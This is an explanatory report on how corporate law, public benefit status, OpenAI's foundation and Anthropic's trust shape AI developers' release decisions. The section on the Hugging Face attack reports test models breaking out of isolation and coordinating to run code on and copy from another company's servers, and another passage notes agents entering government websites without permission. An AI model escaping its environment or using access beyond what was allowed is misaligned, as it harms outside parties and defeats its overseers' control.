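A 2025 Texas law, SB 29, wrote the business judgment rule into statute and lets a listed company set a minimum stake, up to 3% of its stock, for bringing a derivative suit. At a company worth $1.75 trillion, a 3% minimum would be $52.5 billion, so a pension fund with $10 billion of shares could not sue alone. But directors in Texas can still be liable for knowingly violating the law, so a safety statute can create duties for them too, provided someone owns enough shares to enforce those duties.

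### A board that hears of a 1% risk

Suppose the safety team at the $1 trillion developer tells the board that a new model has a 1% chance of causing the $20 trillion disaster. The release would break no statute, and the directors have no conflict of interest. On average, shareholders would gain $89 billion, while society would lose $101 billion if the company's earnings are the only benefit counted.

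If the directors question the safety team, hire an outside expert, discuss the matter at two meetings and vote to release the model, a shareholder who sues them after a disaster will probably lose. The directors were informed, they believed they were serving the company, and their reporting system had worked. Delaware's courts dismissed an oversight claim against Citigroup's directors after the bank lost billions of dollars on risky mortgages, because the bank had procedures for monitoring risk. A lawyer could argue that accepting a 1% chance of mass death is criminally reckless and that the release therefore broke the law, but that would be a novel claim.

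If the directors vote to wait instead, a shareholder who sues over the lost $89 billion will probably lose too. The board only has to believe in good faith that waiting is better for the company, perhaps because it doubts that the risk is as low as 1%.

Directors who never asked about the danger would be more exposed to liability. Safety is as central to an AI developer as clean ice cream was to Blue Bell, and a board with no process for hearing about it might face the same kind of claim that Blue Bell's directors did. The absence of a comparable safety statute would still help the directors, because they could say they had merely misjudged a business risk, whereas Blue Bell's board had failed to monitor compliance with food safety law.

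Suppose the developer's published framework under SB 53 rules out any release with more than a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. If the directors knowingly approve a model that exceeds this limit, California can fine the company up to $1 million. The directors lose the protection of the business judgment rule and the exculpation clause, and could owe the company damages for its losses in a disaster. The simplest way for them to avoid this is to raise the limit before they vote. SB 53 allows this if the company publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days, by which time the model may already be on sale.

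## Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. Delaware introduced the form in 2013. The claim that it makes an AI developer safer could mean that it permits the board to be cautious, requires the board to be cautious, or makes caution likely. The statute and the courts determine what the form permits and requires, but whether it makes caution likely depends on how PBCs behave.

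### The Delaware statute

Under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. This can be almost any good effect on people other than the shareholders, including an artistic, religious or technological one. Anthropic's is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. A board could cite those words to justify either holding a model back or releasing one that might speed up medical research.

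Section 365 requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit, but it doesn't set weights for them. Two boards could therefore both balance these interests and reach opposite decisions. In the worked example, a release with a 2% chance of disaster gives shareholders an expected gain of $78 billion and everyone else an expected loss of $380 billion. A board that gave other people's losses a tenth of the weight of shareholders' gains would approve the release, while a board that gave them a third of the weight would refuse.

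The same section protects directors who make this judgment. A director satisfies her duties if her decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not normally count as a conflict of interest, so a co-founder with $20 billion of stock can usually vote on a release as a disinterested director. If directors without a conflict fail to balance the interests at all, a court applying an exculpation clause cannot treat that failure as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise, so the directors would probably owe no damages.

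Section 366 requires the company to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those affected. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress. The company does not have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that.

### Who can enforce the balance

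Only shareholders can sue a board for failing to balance their financial interests with the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Under Section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, directors owe no duty to those people or to the people the benefit is meant to serve. A family that lost someone in an engineered pandemic could sue the company, but could not sue its directors for neglecting the benefit of humanity.

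Section 367 also excludes small shareholders. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. At Anthropic's closing price on its first day of trading, $2 million would buy about 20,600 shares, which a pension fund could easily own. Private companies have only the 2% threshold, so when investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion in October 2025, shareholders would have needed about $10 billion in shares to sue. Victims of a disaster could not qualify by buying shares afterward, because Delaware generally requires shareholders who sue on a company's behalf to have owned shares at the time of the decision they are challenging.

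Most shareholders have little reason to enforce a balance that may cost them money. Diversified owners are an exception, since a disaster would damage their other investments. McRitchie failed to establish that Meta's directors had a duty to consider such losses, but at a PBC an index fund could argue that the other companies in its portfolio are among those materially affected.

### The first ruling on directors' duties

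Delaware's courts first gave direct guidance on public benefit corporations in July 2026, according to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a lender to international students that urgently needed cash in early 2025. Two funds that already owned about a quarter of its stock offered $20 million in return for the right to convert nearly $109 million that MPower owed them into shares at $2.25 each. Investors had valued the shares at $15.50 in 2021. The conversion would raise the funds' stake to nearly 85%. Holders of more than half the stock asked for a shareholder vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one.

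Some shareholders sued, and the court dismissed their claims in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026). Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price for shareholders. Cook held that directors of a PBC have no such duty, because they must weigh other interests too. The shareholders had alleged only that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal, not that it failed to inform itself about the other two interests, so they could not overcome the protection in section 365.

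### If the board withholds a profitable model

Suppose the $1 trillion developer is a PBC, and its directors withhold the model because of the 2% risk. A shareholder sues over the $78 billion shareholders could have expected to gain. If the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, the shareholder would almost certainly lose. The MPower case is the closest precedent, since the shareholders in that case also thought the directors had given up too much of their money.

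Defenders of PBCs argue that a PBC's directors cannot excuse recklessness by claiming that the law made them put profit first. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) concluded from the MPower ruling that these directors "can and must balance" the three interests.

Critics reply that directors of ordinary corporations already lacked this excuse because of the business judgment rule. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, notes that even scholars who think Delaware requires boards to serve shareholders accept that boards have wide latitude to protect others. An ordinary board can protect itself legally just by stating that caution serves shareholders in the long run.

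The critics are mostly right about model releases, since an ordinary board would probably win the same lawsuit, although it would need a reason connected to shareholders' interests. A PBC's board could record in its minutes that a release would be good for shareholders but too dangerous for everyone else. This could help a safety team that would otherwise have to find a commercial argument for every delay. It might also influence directors who wrongly believe they must maximise profit.

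PBC status makes a bigger difference when someone wants to buy the company. In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter in 2022 that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong person to police public debate. Delaware law gives boards more freedom to refuse a sale than this suggests, but once an ordinary corporation's board decides to sell control, it must seek the best price. A PBC's board could sell an AI developer to a careful rival even if a careless one offered 30% more.

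### If the board releases a dangerous model

If the directors released the model despite the 2% risk, a shareholder who sued them for neglecting the public benefit would probably lose too. This outcome is less certain because the MPower ruling did not concern a claim of this kind.

If the directors had heard from the safety team and discussed the danger to the public, their decision would count as informed. A plaintiff would then have to show that they had a conflict of interest or that nobody of sound judgment would approve the decision. Cook treated the second question as one of corporate waste, which in Delaware means that the company got nothing at all for what it gave. A release expected to earn $100 billion would clearly not be waste, however many people it endangered. But Cook was considering a loan, and another judge might read the same words differently in a case about mass death.

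The shareholder's claim would be stronger if the directors had never considered the public at all. Cook thought a plaintiff might conceivably show bad faith by alleging that directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance the interests. But he pointed out that section 365 prevents such a failure from counting as bad faith under an exculpation clause if the directors have no conflict. An exculpation clause covers only damages, so a court might still be able to block a release if shareholders learned of the danger in time. MPower's shareholders sued more than four months after the deal, and the court refused to speed up the case.

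Shareholders also need evidence of what the board discussed. Cook faulted MPower's shareholders for not requesting company records before complaining that the board had done no balancing. The law firm Akerman advises PBC boards to record in their minutes that they considered all three interests. A board that follows this advice will be hard to sue, even if it gave little weight to safety.

Directors who ignored the danger entirely could face a claim for breaching their duty of oversight, which also applies at ordinary companies. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose a law requiring AI startups to have a board safety committee. Such a committee could protect the directors in court without stopping them from approving a dangerous release.

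The statute may also protect investors who push for a release. Shareholders can sometimes sue an investor for helping directors breach their duties, and an exculpation clause does not prevent this. But Cook noted that directors who meet the conditions in section 365 have satisfied their duties, so no one can have helped them commit a breach. A supplier that pressed a PBC's board to release a model could benefit from that protection.

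The form therefore allows directors to be cautious but requires little more of them than following a process. Companies can add to it. OpenAI has added a stricter clause on safety decisions, and Anthropic has added a trust that elects most of its board.

### How benefit corporations behave

Evidence on whether PBCs are more careful in practice is limited, partly because none was publicly traded before 2017. Dammann studied the charters of all 19 PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies that had not yet bought a business. He compared 17 of these PBCs with 340 ordinary companies of similar size that had traded for as long.

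Only four of the 19 charters required a supermajority vote to give up PBC status, although 13 of the other 15 required one to change other provisions. None made it easier for shareholders to sue over neglect of the public benefit, and PBCs restricted shareholder lawsuits as much as ordinary companies did. The two groups also had essentially the same board makeup and ratings on environmental and social issues.

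Dammann is more optimistic than these results might suggest. He found that 16 of the 19 had at least one of three signs of commitment: a supermajority rule, shares with unequal votes, or certification by B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental impact. Companies whose law firms had more experience with PBC listings were also more likely to have protective provisions, so he thinks weak charters may partly reflect their lawyers' inexperience. But unequal votes are a poor sign of commitment to the public, since Meta and Alphabet have them too and they protect the public benefit only while the founders support it.

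None of this shows what a board does when pursuing the public benefit is expensive. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy expert at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the "real test" would come then. Other experts in the article thought Anthropic had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

Many companies have neglected even the duty to report. Penn State's *Benefit Corporations* describes early studies of benefit corporations in general that found less than 10% compliance. Many of the companies studied were probably small, and a large listed company would find it harder to skip a report unnoticed. Delaware's statute sets no express penalty for failing to report, while a few states impose fines or can revoke the company's benefit status. But a company can comply fully while reporting on goals that have little to do with its most dangerous products.

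There is little systematic evidence on how PBCs perform after listing. In 2021, The National Law Review's *Public Benefit Corporations are Going Public* described investors as welcoming two early listings. Axios suggested that Anthropic's PBC status might lead some investors to pay less for its shares. Anthropic's share sale in November succeeded despite any such discount, but nobody can tell what investors would have paid for shares in an otherwise identical ordinary company.

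### Companies that gave up the status

Delaware has made it easier to become a PBC. From 2015, a company needed approval from two-thirds of its voting power, but lawmakers dropped the supermajority requirement in 2020, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. When the software company Veeva sought to convert in early 2021, shareholder support exceeded 99%, according to The National Law Review. This suggests that few shareholders expected a large loss.

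Dammann explains that a Delaware PBC can also become an ordinary company through a simple charter amendment. Unless the charter requires more, founders with a bare majority of the votes could approve the change without any other shareholder's support.

The shoe company Allbirds gave up its PBC status in 2026. It had agreed to sell its brand for $39 million, about 1% of its peak market value in 2021, and Fortune (2026) reported in April that the company planned to rent out computing power for AI instead. It asked shareholders to remove its commitment to environmental conservation from the charter, and in June they approved the amendment by about 26.9 million votes to 28,038, according to Allbirds' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Intelligize's *Allbirds Does Some Sole Searching* notes that the shares had risen 641% after the company announced its new business. Allbirds dropped its stated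 benefit when it changed its business plan, but it was a failing company with little left to protect, so its case is weaker evidence about how a profitable PBC would act.

Elon Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, with the aim of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report. This is more than Delaware requires of Anthropic. xAI was growing when it dropped the status in May 2024, during Musk's legal fight with OpenAI. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reported the change only the following year, citing records filed with Nevada's secretary of state.

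## OpenAI: a foundation that appoints the board and can halt a release

A public benefit written into a charter does little if the people who control the company can drop it. One remedy is a mission guardian, a person or body that can override investors to protect the company's stated mission. OpenAI has had one since 2019, when its nonprofit took control of the new for-profit subsidiary. The mission of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

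### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him then left the board (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

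An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to Altman's dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, put more weight on safety in 2024. She said he had withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety processes. The two accounts are partly compatible, since directors who cannot trust what the chief executive tells them cannot judge whether a model is safe. But no particular release seems to have prompted the decision, so the episode is only indirect evidence of what would happen if a board tried to stop one.

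The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and investors had no vote on the decision. But OpenAI's value depended on employees who could leave and on computing power from Microsoft. Many employees also had money at stake because they were about to sell part of their holdings in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the directors had refused to reverse the dismissal, they might have controlled a nearly empty company while its former employees did the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. Even a director who cared only about the mission could therefore reasonably have backed down.

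Employees and investors would have to give up much less if the board halted one release than if it replaced Altman. The company would keep its leader, safety researchers might support the decision, and investors would lose some revenue rather than most of their investment. The board could therefore probably win a dispute over a release more easily than it could replace him. But if he refused to obey, the directors would have to consider dismissing him again.

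### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to let the for-profit company run the business while the nonprofit concentrated on charity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review two months earlier. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose the recapitalisation that removed the profit caps and gave the foundation 26% of the company. Their conditions are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

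The foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and also lets it remove any of them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change the mission or sell the business. It also needs that approval to issue other shares that carry a vote on electing directors, with an exception mainly for acquisitions.

Investors also have a limited power to remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that campaigned against the original plan, explains that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove a director, but shareholders other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to favor it, so Microsoft could block it by voting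 its 27% against it too. The foundation would also choose the replacement for any director removed. Investors are therefore unlikely to take over the board this way, although the threat of removal might worry a director they particularly disliked.

### Safety decisions without shareholders' interests

Directors of a public benefit corporation usually balance several interests, but on safety and security, OpenAI's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

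In the worked example, OpenAI's directors would have to disregard the $78 billion that shareholders expect to gain from the release. The exception could matter even more for precautions such as the $30 billion safeguard. Shareholders would refuse to pay for it, but directors who must disregard the cost to shareholders have little reason to reject it.

Directors could still approve the release for reasons connected to the mission. One might think humanity is safer if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and that staying ahead takes revenue. The attorneys general required the company to adopt the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that partly counters this argument. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. But *Not For Private Gain* points out that the promise is not in the company's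 certificate of incorporation, which would make it legally binding.

The agreements do not fully define "safety and security". Under the California agreement, the term includes everything that members of the foundation's Safety and Security Committee do in that role. The agreement describes the committee's task as overseeing safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". A September 2024 board resolution sets out the committee's powers in more detail, but OpenAI has not published it.

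Testing and releasing a model clearly fall within this description. Lobbying against a safety law may not, and Not For Private Gain criticizes the agreements for not mentioning it. The description probably also excludes a contract for computing power that the company can afford only if its next model arrives on time. Directors could therefore consider shareholders' interests when signing such a contract, which could make delaying the model very expensive a year later.

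OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the board, and Altman was one of its first members, according to OpenAI (2024). He left that September, when Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Under the agreements, the committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. SB 53 allows management to loosen those thresholds shortly before a release, but the committee could still halt the release.

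### Nearly the same people on both boards

Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, including Altman and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. When the foundation decides whether to remove a company director, most of the people voting are therefore company directors themselves.

Not For Private Gain (2026) counts six directors who also have business ties to OpenAI. Altman has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, while Taylor and Adam D'Angelo run companies that use its models. David Vélez and Robin Vince lead the banks Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers, and Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers. The company's board must have a majority of independent directors, but the board itself decides whether such ties compromise a director's judgment. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert, told Stokel-Walker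 that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

One advantage of overlapping boards is that the foundation's directors know what the company is doing, but they don't need votes on the company's board to get that information. Kolter, who is only on the foundation's board, can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives whatever its directors regularly receive.

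The agreements gave the foundation a year to add a second director who was not on the company's board. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop a standard method of training models on human feedback. The OpenAI Foundation said he joined the committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI, called this the bare minimum because nine directors still have duties to both organisations.

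Christiano is nonetheless an unusual choice for a company that wants an easy approval. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that rapid AI progress could cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make this risk acceptable. He also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He has one vote on the committee, but he can recognise a weak safety test and could draw public attention by resigning.

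### Enforcing and changing the agreements

If OpenAI breaks the California agreement, the state's attorney general can sue in San Francisco Superior Court, though the agreement sets no fines. Both attorneys general can also enforce the foundation directors' duty to the mission under charity law. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. These powers give the public an enforcer that it lacks at an ordinary public benefit corporation.

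However, an attorney general would have to learn of the danger in time, and depends heavily on OpenAI for information. Senior executives meet California's office quarterly, and members of a foundation committee are available twice a year. A model could go from its first worrying test to release between two meetings. Attorneys general also have other goals. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state among his achievements, alongside safety.

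Musk sued to hold OpenAI to its original purpose, but the verdict in May 2026 went against him. The attorneys general remain the outsiders best placed to enforce the foundation's duties.

Neither side can end the California agreement without the other's written consent. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction in the foundation's Class N rights. The attorney general has no veto, but could use the time to go to court. The foundation must also give notice before materially changing the committee's authority, but the agreement sets no minimum notice period.

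The foundation's own board could do the most to weaken the arrangement. The foundation controls the company's directors only while it holds the Class N stock, and the agreement leaves it free to give up that stock. Doing so would presumably count as a change of control and require notice, but the foundation's board would make the decision, and nine of its 11 members are also directors of the company.

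### How the committee has used its power

Altman normally makes the first decision on a release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published rules for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough, as Stokel-Walker explains. The company also had to give the committee an "effective approval right" by contract, but it has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether each release needs the committee's consent or can go ahead unless the committee objects. This could matter a lot because the committee's members are part-time directors, who may not object to a danger they have had no time to study.

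The best evidence of what the committee does comes from Musk's lawsuit. Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that its requests for information had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain calls this encouraging but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. The delays may have lasted days or months, and some may have come before the 2025 agreements. Management may have accepted them easily because they cost the company little.

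OpenAI delayed a more important model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 because its own researchers were worried, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorized behavior. The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before.

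The delay shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but it is weak evidence about the foundation, because Beaumont does not describe any role the committee played. OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Its agents had recently entered government websites without permission, and it announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

### The attack on Hugging Face

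The power to halt a release cannot prevent harm that a model causes before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain describes the incident using OpenAI's technical report and other investigations. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack, running code on Hugging Face's servers and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

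Employees had several chances to stop it. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed the problem and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI's software for monitoring models' reasoning was not running on these tests.

The committee's authority covers development as well as release, so it could probably have required a halt if it had known about the earlier warnings. It is not public whether anyone told the committee. Delaware's oversight duty suggests how important such reporting is, since Blue Bell's directors faced possible liability partly because test results never reached them.

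In its September 2026 review, the coalition Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. The attack shows serious mistakes, but it is fairly weak evidence of noncompliance because engineers can misjudge a warning without thinking about shareholders. The coalition also opposed the restructuring from the start, and it acknowledges that much of the relevant information is private.

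Its complaint about resources is stronger. The reviewers found no public sign that the foundation had staff to help the committee oversee the company, although the agreements entitle it to the company's personnel and technology free of charge. The foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and had no chief executive of its own. Taylor, who chairs the foundation, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". If he meant this literally, he sees the foundation's main safety function as the company's responsibility.

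The review also criticises the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had promised to review at least once a year but had not updated since April 2025. The framework did not specify safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI had said in August that it would update the framework and add safeguards, but in the meantime the committee had no settled standard for judging the model.

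OpenAI published a second, narrower framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules. According to the review, the new framework leaves out the older one's commitment to stop development when a model reaches critical capability in certain areas. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the new framework. Directors who broke only the older commitment would probably not be knowingly violating SB 53, so a shareholder would find it harder to hold them liable. The committee could still enforce that commitment.

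### The planned share listing

OpenAI may soon find delays harder to accept. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) describes reports that OpenAI's annual revenue was running at roughly $50 billion in early December, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal expectations. The company was also struggling to raise $20 billion from investors and expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. But a source told Forlini that it had $130 billion available. At the rate expected for 2026, a 90-day delay would use about $11 billion, so OpenAI could afford to wait even if its investors were unhappy.

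OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a share listing in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September, Sam Altman ruled out a listing that year, saying it was an "ill-advised moment" given the work needed on safety (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). The company now plans to list in 2027.

Selling new shares would reduce the foundation's percentage of the company but not its power to appoint directors, which comes from the Class N stock. The California agreement makes no exception for a stock market listing. Not For Private Gain nevertheless calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract will remain in force after a listing, since bankers and new investors may ask for changes.

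A listing would also let many more shareholders sue over how the board balances interests. The minimum stake needed to sue would fall to $2 million from about $17 billion, based on the $852 billion valuation in CBS News's *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. A pension fund worried about a catastrophe could then claim that the board had neglected the public benefit, and a hedge fund could claim that it had neglected profits by wrongly treating a decision as a safety matter.

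## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board, and the dispute over such arrangements

OpenAI's foundation owns 26% of the company it is supposed to restrain, so it profits from a successful release along with the other shareholders. Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to choose most of its directors. The trustees hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) noted in July when it announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman. They would therefore gain nothing from the release in the worked example, from which shareholders could expect to gain $78 billion.

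Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an essay by the law professor John Morley and Anthropic's outside lawyers, presents it as a supplement to the public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company may put the public ahead of profit, but shareholders normally elect them and have little reason to re-elect someone who costs them money. If disinterested trustees elect the directors instead, a cautious director can keep her seat. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company was thinking of "key junctures" where its decisions would have consequences far beyond Anthropic. Releasing a dangerous model would be such a juncture, unlike most commercial decisions.

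### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has had five classes of stock since its listing in November. Two carry a claim on profits, and the other three only divide control over the company.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
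| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Shareholders elect the other three directors in the general vote, and Zinner explains that the founders have enough votes to fill those seats without any other shareholder's support. New stock cannot dilute their majority, and they would keep it even if they gave away nearly all their own shares. But if most of the founders do not agree, according to Lichtenberg, their votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A falling-out among the founders over safety could let outside shareholders choose these three directors.

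The founders' share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days. The trust would still choose four directors, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would also begin to serve staggered three-year terms. Companies have used such terms to slow hostile takeovers, and the terms could also slow the trustees unless they could still remove directors mid-term.

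The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. Before making an appointment, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee, which includes Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board. The notice gives management a chance to object but does not give the committee a veto.

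The trust fills four of the seven board seats, but its majority is less secure than it looks. Zinner reports that one of the four appointments needs an additional approval, and that in some cases a contested appointment by the trust goes to a vote of employees. If the trust could not get that additional approval, it would have three directors, the same number as the founders.

An empty seat has a similar effect. According to the online post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust gained the right to elect four directors in February 2026, but one of its directors resigned in May and it had not replaced him by early October. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. With the seat empty, the trust's directors could not outvote the others for more than four months.

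### Who has the last word on a release

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Dario Amodei and a designated officer normally decide whether to release a model. The trust has a direct say only when Anthropic justifies the release largely by the risks of rivals' models. Under the prospectus, the trustees otherwise have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

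Trustees who wanted to stop any other release would have to persuade the board or change its members. Anthropic told investors that the trust can generally remove the directors it elected. Four new directors could outvote the other three, order a delay and dismiss Amodei if he refused. The board therefore has the formal authority to stop a release, but using it against a determined chief executive could lead to the kind of confrontation that OpenAI's board lost in November 2023. OpenAI's safety committee can now halt a single release without replacing anyone.

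The trustees also have to learn of a danger in time. Anthropic has sent them reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it, and it consults them on changes to the scaling policy. Its pre-listing charter also required it to warn them before transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. In October the board's safety and risk committee consisted of two directors chosen by the trust: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

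The trust had some influence on the restricted release of Mythos Preview in April and on revisions of the scaling policy. This influence is hard to measure, since management may have wanted the same thing. There is less evidence of trustees pressing the company to do something it would rather avoid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August risk report but had not, and he thinks it should next time.

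Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust. The company plans to publish such a report every year, which is more than Delaware requires. The commentary gives the trustees a regular opportunity to criticise the company in public, but in the rest of the report Anthropic assesses its own progress towards goals it chooses itself.

None of the four trustees at the time of the listing had made a career in AI safety. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Bernanke is an economist, and Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, is a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds may suit them to choosing directors, but they would need expert help to challenge a technical safety assessment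 days before a launch. When Stubbs joined, Kahn (2026) predicted in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the listing would put increasing pressure on the whole structure.

### Whether anyone can dismiss the trust

The trustees own no shares, but they are less independent than that suggests if displeased investors can take away their powers. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. It also objected that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic calls the provision that gives stockholders this power over the trust a "failsafe". Before the listing, the reported threshold for using it was 85%.

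The charter in force just before the listing contained no such provision. As loops explains, it allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and a supermajority of several classes of shares. Loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

The founders' new share changes who could use such a power. Outside investors now have less than half the general vote, so they could not reach a supermajority on their own. If the 85% threshold still existed and applied to the general vote, the founders would need the support of about 70% of the Class A votes to meet it.

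Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. KSL reports that the prospectus also provides for the trust's stock ceasing to exist, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The trust is therefore not necessarily permanent. It is unclear whether a supermajority of shareholders could still end it without the employees, but outside investors would almost certainly need the founders' support.

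This probably makes the trust safer from investors who want a quick profit. On the earlier estimate, a founder with nearly all her wealth in the company would accept at most a 2.9% chance of disaster, compared with 9.1% for shareholders in general. But the same arrangement gives the trust little protection when the founders want to release a model. They include the chief executive, who normally makes that decision.

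### Ben & Jerry's

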